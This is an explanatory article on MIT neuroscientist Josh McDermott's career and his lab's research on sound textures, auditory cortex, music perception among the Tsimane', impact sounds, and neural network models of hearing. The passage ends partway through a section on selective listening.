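# Josh McDermott: his career and research on human and machine hearing

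## Who is Josh McDermott, and how did he come to study hearing?

Josh McDermott is a professor of brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he heads the Laboratory for Computational Audition. Computational audition is the study of hearing using computer models that take in sound. His lab plays sounds to people and measures what they hear, builds models to do the same tasks, and compares the models' results with people's. On his web page, McDermott says the lab's long-term goals are to understand how humans get information from sound, to improve treatment for people with impaired hearing, and to enable machines to interpret sound as people do. He first trained in vision research, and most of his early publications are about what people see.

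### Hearing, and the tools for studying it

A sound starts when an event makes the air vibrate. The vibration travels as a pressure wave and pushes each eardrum back and forth. Everything a listener learns by ear arrives as two signals, each a single quantity that changes over time. McDermott wrote in *The Computational Basis of Human Audition*, a grant summary for the James S. McDonnell Foundation, that the brain has to work out from these signals what happened in the world. Small bones pass the vibration to the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear where different places respond to different frequencies. Cells there turn the motion into electrical signals, which travel along the auditory nerve, through the brainstem and the thalamus, to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sound. Its primary areas process the signals before its nonprimary areas do.

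When several people talk at once, their voices add together before they reach the eardrum, and countless combinations of voices could have produced the same sum. Following one voice in such a mixture is called the cocktail party problem. McDermott calls perceptual problems of this kind "ill-posed," a term from mathematics, because the data fit many answers and the brain needs further knowledge or assumptions to choose among them.

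Psychoacoustics is the experimental study of how the physical properties of sound relate to what people hear. In a typical experiment, researchers change one property, such as the frequency of a tone, and ask listeners whether they notice. Researchers often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to see where in the brain a sound has its effects. fMRI detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity, and can locate that activity to within a few millimeters. But it is slow, because the blood takes seconds to respond, while a spoken syllable lasts only a fraction of a second.

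An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in stages. Each unit adds up the outputs of units in the stage before it, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. To train a network to recognize words, researchers give it recordings whose words they already know, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with a very large number of recordings. The training includes no information about how people hear, so if a network trained only to recognize words makes the same mistakes as human listeners, the mistakes may come from the task itself.

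### Faces, London and moving crosses

McDermott entered Harvard in 1994, intending to study mathematics and physics. Harvard had no neuroscience major, so he put together his own, with a focus on vision, according to the MIT News profile *Josh McDermott seeks to replicate the human auditory system*. He graduated in 1998. His adviser was Nancy Kanwisher, a cognitive neuroscientist who uses brain imaging. He also did some research on sound as an undergraduate. His CV, last updated in February 2013, lists two conference abstracts from 1996 on how the sleeping brain processes sound and speech.

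His best-known work from Harvard is a 1997 paper with Kanwisher and Marvin Chun on what they named the fusiform face area. They used fMRI to compare people's brain activity when they looked at faces and when they looked at assorted common objects. A region of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces. According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, the region appeared only in the right hemisphere in about half the subjects and on both sides in the rest. Kanwisher and her coauthors suggested that the region might be specialized for perceiving faces, and allowed that other regions might also take part.

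Researchers have confirmed the fusiform face area many times but still disagree about what it does. Some think its processing is specific to faces and probably has a genetic basis. Others think it serves expertise of any kind, and responds most to faces because nearly everyone has looked at them since birth. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result*, whose title refers to a family of invented objects used in such tests, describes both positions as still in contention. *Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* does report a broad consensus that recognizing a face involves a network of regions, including the fusiform face area.

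In 1998 McDermott went to University College London on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study in Britain. He spent two years at its newly formed Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit and earned an MPhil with Geoffrey Hinton as his adviser. Hinton is among the main developers of the neural networks described above. McDermott's lab later used such networks heavily, but that isn't evidence that studying with Hinton led to it. McDermott lists no paper with Hinton. At conferences in those years, he presented research on visual motion with Yair Weiss and Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT with whom he had worked since at least 1997. After a spell as an assistant editor at the journal *Nature Neuroscience*, he began a PhD at MIT in 2001 with Adelson as his adviser.

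They asked how the visual system combines small pieces of motion into the movement of whole objects. A nerve cell early in the visual system responds to a small patch of the scene. If a straight edge drifts across that patch, the cell can register only the part of the motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in view. If **n** is the direction perpendicular to the edge and *s* is the speed in that direction, then any velocity **v** with **v** · **n** = *s* fits the measurement, and these velocities form a line. A second edge with a different orientation gives a second line, and the two lines cross at one velocity, which is the right answer if both edges belong to the same object. If they belong to different objects, nothing in the scene is moving at that velocity.

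Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, makes this worse. The outlines meet in a T-shaped junction, which moves differently from the objects themselves. In a demonstration from *Motion Perception and Mid-Level Vision* (McDermott and Adelson, 2004), two overlapping squares slide left and right while the junction between them moves down. The visual system has to somehow disregard that downward motion.

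The stimulus they studied most closely was a cross. A horizontal bar moves up and down as sin *t* while a vertical bar moves from side to side as cos *t*, so the point where they cross moves in a circle. On an empty screen, people see two bars sliding separately. When stationary rectangles cover the ends of the bars, people see one solid cross moving in a circle, although the visible motion is the same.

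The usual explanation relied on the junctions. With the rectangles in place, the bar ends form T-junctions. The visual system takes these as a sign of occlusion and ignores their motion, and what remains is consistent with a circle. McDermott and Adelson (2004), in *Junctions and cost functions in motion interpretation*, tested this by giving the bars and the rectangles the same brightness, which removes the boundary between them and turns each T into an L, a much weaker sign of occlusion. This should have weakened the impression of a solid cross, but it did not. When they made the same kind of change at the center of the cross, by matching the brightness of the two bars, observers saw a solid cross clearly more often.

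They proposed that the visual system avoids "illusory" edges, which an interpretation requires but the image does not show. The bars move and the rectangles stand still, so there must be an edge between them whether the cross is solid or in two pieces, and hiding that edge favors neither interpretation. At the center, only the two-piece interpretation needs an edge between the bars, so hiding it counts against that interpretation alone. In their account, vision settles on the interpretation of the whole scene that requires the fewest illusory edges, with no special rules for junctions. Each graph is based on the judgments of five to seven people, and they conceded in their chapter that no single principle of this kind covered all the phenomena they had collected. They also did not explain the steps by which the brain would find the interpretation with the fewest illusory edges.

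### Music, monkeys and the move to sound

McDermott had always loved music, and during graduate school he took up DJing, on the radio and in clubs. He told MIT News that sound, and the reasons things sound as they do, occupied much of his thinking in those years. The profile describes his doctoral focus as vision, which fits his papers with Adelson, but the dissertation itself is about music. In McDermott (2006), in *Empirical Constraints on the Evolutionary Origins of Music*, the experiments are on monkeys and dogs. Adelson supervised it, and McDermott did much of the work with Marc Hauser, a Harvard psychologist who studied animal cognition. (He signed it in September 2006 and the degree carries the date February 2007, so both years appear in accounts of his career.)

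There were many theories of why humans have music, but little evidence to choose among them. McDermott proposed asking whether a given musical trait is innate, unique to humans, and specific to music, and setting aside the question of what music is for. Animal studies help determine whether a trait is unique to humans. Animals do not make music, so if monkeys share a human response to it, and both species inherited that response from a common ancestor, it must have evolved for some other purpose. Experimenters can also control everything laboratory animals have heard, which they cannot do with human infants, who have heard music since before birth.

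The researchers put each monkey in a V-shaped maze with a hidden loudspeaker at the end of each branch. One sound played for as long as the monkey stayed in the left branch, and another played when it crossed to the right. The researchers treated extra time in one branch as a preference for its sound, and swapped the sounds partway through to cancel any preference for one side. To check the method, they offered a choice between loud and soft noise, and every animal spent more time with the soft noise. In the first study, published in 2004, cotton-top tamarins showed no preference between dissonant combinations of notes and the consonant ones that Western listeners find pleasant, while people tested in a comparable way preferred the consonant ones.

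In *Nonhuman primates prefer slow tempos but dislike music overall* (2007), McDermott and Hauser then tested tempo preferences in tamarins and common marmosets that had never heard music before the experiments. Both species preferred a flute lullaby to German techno. Because those recordings differ in almost every respect, the researchers next used only clicks, and the animals preferred 60 clicks a minute to 400. The preference held when the researchers equalized the total sound energy. They then offered a choice between music and silence. Eight human adults, walking about a room divided by a strip of tape, spent more of their time with the music. The monkeys preferred silence to both a lullaby and Mozart. In the first session of each of these experiments, no monkey spent more than 46 percent of its time on the musical side.

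Most of the experiments used only four or five animals of each species, though the effects were large and consistent. It is less clear what the monkeys were rejecting. In 2009 the psychologist Charles Snowdon and the musician David Teie reported that tamarins respond to music composed especially for them but are largely unmoved by human music (Tenenbaum, 2009, *Monkeys get a groove on, but only to monkey music*). McDermott and Hauser's finding therefore holds for human music, but is weaker evidence about whether monkeys could enjoy other kinds of organized sound. In his dissertation, McDermott concluded cautiously that the large differences between species left open the possibility that humans have capacities specific to music.

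McDermott got his first formal training in hearing at the University of Minnesota in 2007 and 2008, as a postdoctoral fellow with the psychoacoustician Andrew Oxenham. There he worked on pitch and the cocktail party problem. From 2009 to 2012 he was at New York University with Eero Simoncelli, who builds computational models of perception. His work there on sound textures, such as rain and applause, first made him known in the field. He also spent part of 2012 as a visiting researcher in an auditory neuroscience lab at Oxford.

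### The laboratory at MIT

McDermott returned to MIT as an assistant professor in 2013 and set up the Laboratory for Computational Audition. He told MIT News that he came back partly because MIT's brain scientists value computation. He planned to find situations where people succeed and machines fail, run experiments to learn how people do it, and use results from machine hearing to suggest further experiments. In particular, he wanted to learn how listeners recognize everyday sounds, which had received little study compared with speech, and how they separate one sound from a mixture. The lab also studies music, partly through fieldwork in Bolivia with people who have heard little Western music.

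MIT granted him tenure from July 1, 2020, according to MIT News' *Nine MIT School of Science professors receive tenure for 2020* (2020). He was a full professor by March 2026, when MIT News' *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”* (2026) reported on his lab's latest model. On July 1, 2026, he began a renewable five-year term as the Uncas (1923) and Helen Whitaker Professor. The chair funds research and is meant for faculty whose work crosses disciplines, according to the McGovern Institute's *Two McGovern faculty appointed to named professorships at MIT* (2026). His department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, lists the chair in its online directory, but outdated text on the same page still calls him an associate professor. He is also associate head of the department.

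McDermott belongs to two research centers as well as his department. He has been an associate investigator at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research since 2018. The institute's faculty run their own labs and hold posts in academic departments. He is also an investigator at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), which studies intelligence in brains and computers. CBMM listed him as one of the principal investigators of a research module while he was still an assistant professor.

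The McDonnell Foundation named McDermott a Scholar in Understanding Human Cognition in 2012, with $600,000 over six years for his program on recognition and separation. In 2015 he received a CAREER Award, the National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. The McGovern Institute also lists departmental prizes for advising undergraduates in 2014 and 2018.

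The National Academy of Sciences gave McDermott a Troland Research Award in 2018. It gives two of these $75,000 awards a year for "unusual achievement by young investigators" in experimental psychology, with an age limit of 40. In the announcement, quoted in CBMM's *Prof. Josh McDermott to receive 2018 NAS Troland Research Award* (2018), the Academy credited him with pioneering the study of sound texture and cited his research on reverberation, pitch, music in remote cultures, and the separate regions of auditory cortex that analyze speech and music.

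## What have his experiments shown about how people hear?

Much of what McDermott has found about human hearing comes from studying sounds that people tend to ignore, such as rain, fire, or a swamp full of insects. These sounds, called sound textures, consist of many similar events. Their details never repeat but their overall character stays constant, so listeners can't recognize rain by matching it to a remembered recording. In *Sound Texture Perception via Statistics of the Auditory Periphery*, McDermott and Simoncelli (2011) proposed that the brain relies on summary statistics, such as averages, variances and correlations, taken over a stretch of sound. They tested this while McDermott was at New York University by measuring these statistics in real recordings and generating new sounds with the same values.

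### Making a texture out of noise

The procedure starts with a simplified model of the ear. A computer program passes a seven-second recording through 30 filters, each letting through one band of frequencies, much as places along the cochlea do. The bands run from 52 to 8,844 hertz and get wider at higher frequencies, as in the ear. In each band, the program measures the envelope, which is how the band's strength rises and falls over time. It then raises the envelope to the power 0.3, because the cochlea responds proportionally less to intense sounds.

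A second set of 20 filters sorts the fluctuations of each envelope by speed, from 0.5 to 200 cycles a second. Similarly, many nerve cells in the midbrain and thalamus respond best to particular speeds. The program computes 1,515 statistics from the envelopes and the outputs of these filters, called "modulation bands."

| Class of statistic | Number | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Moments of each envelope (mean, variance, skew, kurtosis) | 128 | How strong a band is on average, and whether its energy comes steadily or in bursts |
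| Correlations between envelopes | 189 | Whether different frequencies get louder together |
| Power in each modulation band | 640 | How fast a band fluctuates: quickly for insects, slowly for ocean waves |
| Correlations across frequencies at one modulation speed | 366 | Whether different frequencies share their slow fluctuations, their fast ones or both |
| Correlations across modulation speeds at one frequency | 192 | Whether events start or stop abruptly |

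These measures are simple. For example, the correlation between two envelopes *s*₁(*t*) and *s*₂(*t*), with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, is the average over time of (*s*₁ − *μ*₁)(*s*₂ − *μ*₂) / (*σ*₁*σ*₂). It is 1 if the envelopes rise and fall together and near 0 if they vary independently. Applause produces high correlations because a handclap contains many frequencies at once, while a stream produces much lower ones.

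To make a new sound, the program takes a sample of random noise and computes the same statistics. It adjusts the noise's envelopes in small steps that bring these statistics closer to the recording's, then adds the bands back together. Adding them disturbs the envelopes somewhat, so the program repeats the cycle up to 60 times. The result is not a copy of the recording, because seven seconds of sound contain 140,000 sample values and 1,515 statistics leave most of that detail free to vary. Different starting noise gives a different sound with the same statistics.

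The reasoning comes from research on visual texture, to which Simoncelli had contributed. If people recognize a texture by certain statistics, any two sounds that share those statistics should sound like the same kind of thing. The program imposes only those statistics on the noise, so if the result sounds like rain, the statistics contain enough information to identify rain. If it does not, listeners must be sensitive to something the statistics leave out. A failure is more conclusive than a success, because some other set of measurements might also succeed. For example, *A two-stage spectral model for sound texture perception* later offered a different model.

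### Which statistics mattered, and which sounds failed

In the first experiment, ten listeners chose a name for each sound from a list of five. They did poorly when the synthetic sounds matched the original recordings only in the average power in each frequency band. They improved as the researchers added more statistics, and with the full set they did nearly as well as with the originals.

Matching only the envelope moments often made water sound realistic, but it made most other textures sound like water too. The moments describe each frequency band separately, so the synthetic bands fluctuate independently of one another. Real water apparently behaves much like this, with many brief events that each occupy a narrow range of frequencies. Using four times as many filters did not significantly improve identification. Most other textures needed the statistics that relate one band to another.

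The researchers then left out one class of statistics at a time. Ten listeners heard a recording followed by two synthetic versions, one complete and one with a class missing, and chose the more realistic one. They chose the complete version more often than chance whichever class was missing. But no class was necessary for every texture. The program starts from noise, so if a texture's values for a class are close to those of noise, the synthetic version nearly matches them even when that class is left out. The correlations across modulation speeds were especially important for sounds with abrupt starts or stops, such as drumbeats and explosions.

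To test whether any large and varied set of measurements would work just as well, the researchers built versions of the model that were less like the ear, by removing the compression or spacing the filters evenly in frequency. Eight listeners preferred the sounds from the ear-like model in every comparison. This is the paper's best evidence that its statistics are related to hearing in particular. McDermott and Simoncelli acknowledged in their supplement that another unnatural model they had not tried might do better.

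Finally, ten listeners rated synthetic versions of all 168 recordings for realism, from 1 to 7. Swamp insects and heavy rain averaged 6.57, and applause in a big room 6.47. A person speaking English came last at 1.20, just below church bells at 1.37. Most of the 16 sounds that averaged below 2 had a clear pitch, a rhythm or strong reverberation. The researchers had thought the model might capture these properties, because they can also stay constant over several seconds.

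They could explain some of the failures. A sound with a clear pitch usually contains frequencies that are all multiples of one lower frequency, and correlations between pairs of broad bands don't capture that pattern. Capturing rhythm may require another round of filtering, applied to the modulation bands. *Cascaded Amplitude Modulations in Sound Texture Perception* later extended the model in this direction. The method also failed on some mixtures, such as sharp clicks over slow swells in the same frequency bands, because it averages events that listeners hear as separate.

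In a commentary on the study, Rabinowitz and King pointed out that many of the well-captured sounds were background sounds, which people are good at ignoring. They suggested that the brain might use a texture's statistics to cancel its effect on whatever else a person is listening to. The synthesis experiments did not test that idea.

### Averages in place of detail

The synthetic sounds showed that statistics are enough to recognize many textures, but listeners might also remember the details. To test this, McDermott, Schemitsch and Simoncelli (2013), in *Summary statistics in auditory perception*, looked for a case where keeping only averages would make people perform worse. The average over a short excerpt depends heavily on which events fall within it, while the average over a long excerpt approaches the texture's usual value. So if people keep only averages, two long excerpts of the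 same rain should be harder to tell apart than two short ones, even though the long ones differ in more places.

On each trial, people heard three excerpts of equal length and said whether the first or the last was the odd one out. The excerpts came in six lengths, from 40 to 2,500 milliseconds. In one task, two different excerpts came from the same texture and the third came from another texture that sounded fairly similar. In the other task, all three came from one texture, and two of them were identical. Of the 19 people who took part, the researchers analyzed the 12 who scored above 85 percent in at least one condition of each task, to exclude people who could not or would not do the tasks.

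With longer excerpts, listeners got better at telling two textures apart but worse at telling apart two excerpts of the same texture. Both effects were highly significant (*P* < 0.001). Listeners were evidently still taking in the later parts of a long excerpt, because those parts helped them identify the texture, but they could not use the same information to compare details.

Longer excerpts also put more time between the details that listeners had to compare, so the researchers checked whether forgetting explained why people did worse with them. They tested a new group with 91-millisecond excerpts and lengthened the silence between them from 0.4 to 2.8 seconds. The longer silence had little effect, and people still did far better than with excerpts lasting 2.5 seconds.

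Two further experiments showed that the decline depends on how dense a sound is. People who knew no German listened to recordings of 1, 7, 29 or 115 German speakers talking at once. Longer excerpts were easier to tell apart when there was one speaker but harder when there were several, and the decline grew with the number of speakers. Results were similar for random drum hits, where longer excerpts were easier to tell apart at 5 hits a second but harder at 60 and 250.

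McDermott and colleagues proposed that memory holds a limited number of acoustic features and that new ones overwrite the old. A dense texture would fill this memory quickly, after which earlier details would survive only as part of a running average. In support of this, people still did poorly when a silent gap separated a short piece at the start or end of a long excerpt from the rest, so that they knew which part to remember.

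The experiments do not identify which averages the brain computes, or over how long a period, since any average over time would settle in the same way. Listeners also retained some detail, as they did somewhat better than chance even with the longest excerpts. A later study, *Distinguishing Fine Structure and Summary Representation of Sound Textures from Neural Activity*, used the same synthesis method to look for the two kinds of representation in the brain.

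### Speech and music in the auditory cortex

McDermott's brain imaging has centered on sounds such as speech and music, which the texture model handled worst. He did much of this work with Kanwisher, his undergraduate adviser, and Sam Norman-Haignere, a neuroscientist then at MIT. An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing many nerve cells. If cells that respond to music lie among cells that respond to other things, the voxel's signal mixes their responses.

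Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct cortical pathways for music and speech revealed by hypothesis-free voxel decomposition*, tried to undo that mixing. They scanned ten people listening to 165 everyday sounds, including speech, music, animal calls and machines. They put the responses in a table *D*, with a row for each sound and a column for each voxel, and searched for two smaller tables, *R* and *W*, whose product was close to *D* (*D* ≈ *RW*). Each column of *R* is a "component," a typical pattern of responses to the 165 sounds. *W* gives the amount of each component in each voxel. The researchers did not specify in the analysis which sounds were speech or music, or where in the brain to look.

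Six components accounted for most of the reliable variation. Four reflected acoustic properties such as frequency and pitch. One responded mainly to speech and another mainly to music, each most strongly in a different part of nonprimary auditory cortex. The preference for music was weak in the raw voxel responses, which may be why earlier fMRI studies had trouble finding it.

The components are inferred, however. Many pairs of tables fit the data equally well, and the program chooses among them using a statistical assumption about how components are spread across voxels. Follow-up work makes the music component more credible. In two papers from 2021 and 2022, listed in the McDermott Lab's *Selected Publications*, researchers reported that music-selective populations of nerve cells arise without musical training and that another population is selective for song. The 2022 study used electrodes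 placed on patients' brains, which measure activity more directly than fMRI does.

Speech and music also differ acoustically from other sounds, so a region that seems selective for speech might instead be responding to a property such as a certain rate of fluctuation. In *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) addressed this by adapting the texture method to synthesize sounds that matched natural ones in how their energy fluctuates over time and across frequency. They then compared the brain's responses to the two sounds in each pair. Primary auditory cortex responded similarly to both. Nonprimary regions did not, which suggests that they respond to more complex structure, such as the phonemes in speech or the melody in music. Neither study shows what those regions contribute to perception, because fMRI records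 activity without changing it. The lab later used the responses to the 165 sounds to test neural networks.

### Consonance among the Tsimane'

McDermott's early work with tamarins found that the monkeys did not share Western listeners' preference for consonance. It left open whether that preference is part of human biology or comes from growing up with Western music. To test this, McDermott needed listeners who had heard little Western music. He found them through Ricardo Godoy, an anthropologist who had long studied the Tsimane', an Indigenous people who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' traditionally sing and play one melodic line at a time, without harmony.

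In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016), McDermott, Schultz, Undurraga and Godoy asked four groups to rate how pleasant sounds were: the Tsimane', an Amazonian people, and residents of a Bolivian town, a Bolivian city and the United States. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. The Bolivian town and city residents preferred consonant chords, and the Americans preferred them more strongly.

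The Tsimane' could tell sounds apart about as well as Westerners could, and their ratings of familiar noises and of acoustic roughness, a harsh fluttering quality, resembled those of the Americans. This suggests that they understood the task and could hear the difference between consonant and dissonant sounds. The study is strong evidence against a universal human preference for consonance. It is weaker evidence about where the preference comes from, because the groups differ in many ways besides the music they have heard.

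In October 2025, the McDermott Lab reported in *Cognition* that Indigenous Amazonians with higher levels of global integration show a preference for consonance, but those with lower levels do not. The 2016 finding therefore does not apply to all Amazonians, or permanently to any group of them. The newer result fits the idea that people acquire the preference through exposure, and it comes from comparing Amazonians with each other instead of with Americans. But Amazonians with more outside contact may also differ in schooling, income or travel, so the result cannot show that music alone is responsible.

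Other parts of musical hearing seem to vary less. In a 2020 study, Amazonians with little exposure to Western music and Americans were both more likely to mistake two notes for a single sound when the notes' frequencies formed a simple ratio, as they do in many consonant intervals. The Amazonians still did not prefer consonant intervals to dissonant ones. People may hear the same relation between notes but differ in whether they like it.

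### Judging objects by their impacts

When a ball hits a board, both vibrate, and the listener hears the sum, so a low, dull sound could come from a heavy ball or a soft board. McDermott, Agarwal and Traer (2024) described most such inferences as ill-posed, like the cocktail party problem. An older theory holds that listeners use simple cues, such as low frequency for a heavy object. It does not explain how they could judge one object when the other also varies.

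McDermott's lab investigated this in a study published in *PNAS* on November 6, 2026, with Vinayak Agarwal and James Traer as first authors. According to Michalowski (2026) in *Sound intuition*, the researchers first surveyed people about what they had recently heard being dropped, struck, tapped or scraped, and used the answers to choose more than 400 objects. They attached a small speaker to each object to make it vibrate and recorded the vibrations at several points. This gave them the object's impulse response, which is how it vibrates after a very brief push.

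An impulse response is roughly a sum of tones, called modes, that each die away at their own rate. In an earlier conference abstract, *Human perception of impact sounds suggests auditory intuitive physics*, Agarwal, Traer and McDermott estimated the modes of real objects, fitted statistical distributions to them and drew new values from those distributions. This let them simulate collisions between imaginary objects with realistic or deliberately unrealistic acoustics.

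In one task, people heard two balls land and judged which was heavier. They were usually right, even when the balls fell on different materials, such as plastic and ceramic, and they hadn't been told this. In another, they judged whether a struck object was resting on a table or held in someone's hands. A hand absorbs vibration and shortens the sound, but so do some materials. Listeners were usually right here too, without knowing the material.

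Agarwal, Traer and colleagues (2026) reported in the preprint *Intuitive knowledge of object acoustics enables perceptual separation of physical variables* that when both colliding objects varied, listeners did worse if the resonances differed from those of real objects. This would be expected if people use their knowledge of how real objects tend to sound to work out what each object contributed. The researchers concluded that listeners have internal models of the physics.

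That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Listeners who had only learned from experience which sounds go with which objects might also do worse with unnatural sounds. The experiment shows that people's judgments depend on the acoustics of real objects, but not whether the brain simulates a collision or uses a learned shortcut. Agarwal's doctoral thesis, *Synthesis and perception of sounds from physical interactions reveals auditory intuitive physics* (2025), presented further evidence for the stronger view, showing that people can remember physical information from a sound as a property of an object and compare it with information from other senses.

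## How did neural networks enter his lab's work, and what have they explained?

In 2016, McDermott published two papers that used neural networks to connect sound with images. His coauthors included Andrew Owens and two computer vision researchers at MIT, Antonio Torralba and William Freeman. The networks took in pictures and learned to predict the accompanying sounds, so they were not models of hearing.

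For *Visually Indicated Sounds* (2016), Owens, Isola and colleagues recorded 977 videos of themselves hitting and scratching objects with a drumstick. They trained a network to predict, from the silent video, how strong the sound was in 42 frequency bands from moment to moment. A program then found the recorded sound closest to the prediction and added it to the video. Viewers who saw an impact once with its real sound and once with the program's choice picked the program's choice as real 40 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the program added a random impact sound instead, viewers picked it 20 percent of the time.

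The researchers also tried generating the sounds from noise, much as in McDermott's texture work. These sounds passed for real 62 percent of the time when the drumstick hit dirt, but only 18 percent when it hit metal. The texture method had likewise done badly with church bells.

The other paper, *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016), used the texture statistics directly. *Learning Sight from Sound* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2017) is a longer version of the same work. The researchers reduced the sound around each video frame to 502 statistics and sorted the results into 30 groups. They then trained a network to predict the group from the frame alone, so nobody had to label the pictures. Beaches sound much alike whatever the light or camera angle, so the network could predict the right group only by detecting the water or something that usually goes with it. Some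 of its units responded mainly to particular kinds of object. Its features were about as useful for recognizing objects and scenes as those from other methods of the time that used no human labels. The McDermott Lab lists another paper with Freeman in 2017 and others with Torralba up to 2022.

### Words and musical genres

*A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses* (Kell, Yamins and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that the lab meant as a model of hearing. The paper's lead authors were Alexander Kell, a graduate student at MIT, and Daniel Yamins of Stanford, who had earlier compared networks trained to recognize objects with the visual cortex. The team trained the network to identify the word in the middle of a two-second speech clip, out of 587 possible words, and to assign a two-second music clip to one of 41 genres. They chose genre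 as the music task mainly because millions of clips already had genre labels. They added background noise to the clips and passed them through a simulated cochlea before feeding them to the network.

A network's performance also depends on its architecture, meaning the number, size and order of its stages. The researchers trained nearly 200 architectures on one task or the other, and the same 12-stage architecture did best on both. They then combined the two tasks in a single network and varied the point where it split into a speech branch and a music branch. Two separate networks performed best, but they needed nearly twice as many weights. Sharing the first seven stages barely reduced accuracy, so the researchers chose that version, with five further stages for each task. The network's two branches resemble the separate speech and music regions that McDermott and his colleagues had found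 in nonprimary auditory cortex. But the network has shared stages because the researchers preferred a smaller network, not because sharing improved accuracy.

Eighteen people did the word task and 111 did the genre task. The word task used clean speech and four kinds of background noise at five levels each, for a total of 21 conditions. The network recognized about as many words as people did and had trouble in the same conditions (*r*² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear match). A direct measure of how much the noise distorted speech in the simulated cochlea predicted human performance much less well (*r*² = 0.37), so differences in distortion did not explain the match. On the genre task, the network was also about as accurate as people, but its confusions between genres only loosely matched theirs (*r*² = 0.25).

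The match between the network's mistakes and people's is informative because Kell and colleagues did not train the network to copy people. A network trained that way would make people's mistakes whatever caused them. This one made similar mistakes because of the task, the training sounds, the simulated cochlea or its own architecture. The researchers thought some clips may be so degraded that any system as good as a person would fail on them. Alternatively, the network may process sound somewhat as the brain does, and a system built differently could be just as accurate but make different mistakes. They could not tell which explanation was right because no other kind of model then performed these tasks at human level.

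They next compared the network with the brain, using the earlier fMRI responses to 165 everyday sounds. They ran the same sounds through the network and recorded each unit's average activation. They then predicted each voxel's response to a sound as a weighted sum of these activations in one stage of the network. They fitted the weights on half the sounds and tested the predictions on the other half. In the median voxel, the network accounted for 69.9 percent of the variation in responses, after a correction for unreliable measurements. An older model with a single stage of filters for fluctuations over time and across frequency accounted for 55.1 percent. The network's advantage depended on training, since the same network with random rather than trained connections did worse than the older model.

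Networks that performed better on the tasks also predicted brain responses better. The researchers compared 798 networks, made by saving 57 architectures at 14 points during training, and found a correlation of 0.87 for the word task and 0.85 for the genre task. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) report that networks trained on more data also matched human behavior and brain responses to everyday sounds more closely.

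The middle stages of the 2018 network best predicted responses in primary auditory cortex, and later stages best predicted those in nonprimary areas. This pattern held when the researchers left out all speech and music, but disappeared when the network had random weights. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) later reported a similar order in most of the networks tested. Alex Huth, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved, said in MIT News' *Machine-learning system processes sounds like humans do* that he had seen no earlier paper with a computational hypothesis about what distinguishes early from higher auditory cortex. The result is good evidence that nonprimary areas respond to more complex features of sound, but weaker evidence that signals pass from primary to nonprimary areas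 in sequence, because the method does not trace connections between them.

The network's later stages also responded less to steady, noise-like sounds than to changing ones, which led the researchers to discover the same difference in fMRI data from nonprimary areas of the brain. Primary areas showed little difference. Suppressing steady noise would help a listener recognize speech over rain or traffic.

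Kell and colleagues acknowledged that people almost certainly do not need millions of labeled examples to learn words. They concluded that different ways of learning can produce similar systems. The network also had no feedback from later stages to earlier ones and no way to represent a listener's goals.

### Retraining as an experiment

If a trained network behaves like a person, researchers can change its training sounds or its simulated ear, retrain it, and check whether it still does. They cannot do the same with people, for example by raising a child in a world without echoes. The lab's main example is sound localization, which Andrew Francl and McDermott studied in *Deep neural network models of sound localization* (2022).

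People locate sounds partly by comparing what reaches their two ears. A sound from the left arrives at the left ear slightly earlier and is louder there. The timing difference is most reliable at low frequencies and the loudness difference at high ones. The outer ear also filters sounds differently depending on their direction, which helps people judge how high up a source is. Francl and McDermott trained a network on simulated two-ear recordings, each with a natural sound from one direction and background noise from several others. The network had to choose the natural sound's direction from 504 options.

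They then ran the network through experiments that other researchers had done with people. In one, the experimenters add a time or level difference to a burst of noise and measure how far its apparent position moves. People rely on time differences for low frequencies and level differences for high ones. Banerjee, Saddler and colleagues (2025) report in *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* that the network did too, and that it was about as accurate as people overall.

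If two loudspeakers play the same sound a few milliseconds apart, people hear it coming from the one that started earlier. This precedence effect is useful in rooms, where echoes arrive late and from misleading directions. Francl and McDermott's network had a similar bias toward the start of a sound. When they retrained it in simulated surroundings that lacked either echoes, background noise or natural sounds, it behaved less like people. This supports the idea that such features of human hearing are adaptations to ordinary surroundings. It does not show whether they come from evolution or experience, because the network's training could stand for either.

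The lab used the same approach to study pitch. In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics* (2021), Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott trained networks to estimate a sound's fundamental frequency, the rate at which its waveform repeats. The best networks reproduced many features of human pitch judgments, but only if the simulated cochlea preserved precise timing and the training sounds were natural.

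Auditory nerve fibers fire in step with a sound's vibrations, to within a fraction of a millisecond. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) retrained networks on several tasks with this timing made less precise. The localization networks then no longer used time differences between the ears. The precision a network needed to behave like a person depended on the task. In an earlier talk, McDermott (2021) reported that degrading the simulated cochlea reproduced some characteristics of human hearing loss.

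### Following one voice

None of these networks could follow one voice among several, because there was no way to specify which voice to follow. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) added a way to do this in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*. In their task, a listener hears a short clip of someone talking (the "cue"), then a mixture in which the same person says something else while others talk or noise plays. The listener reports the word that the cued person said in the middle of the mixture. The network had to choose this word from 800 options.

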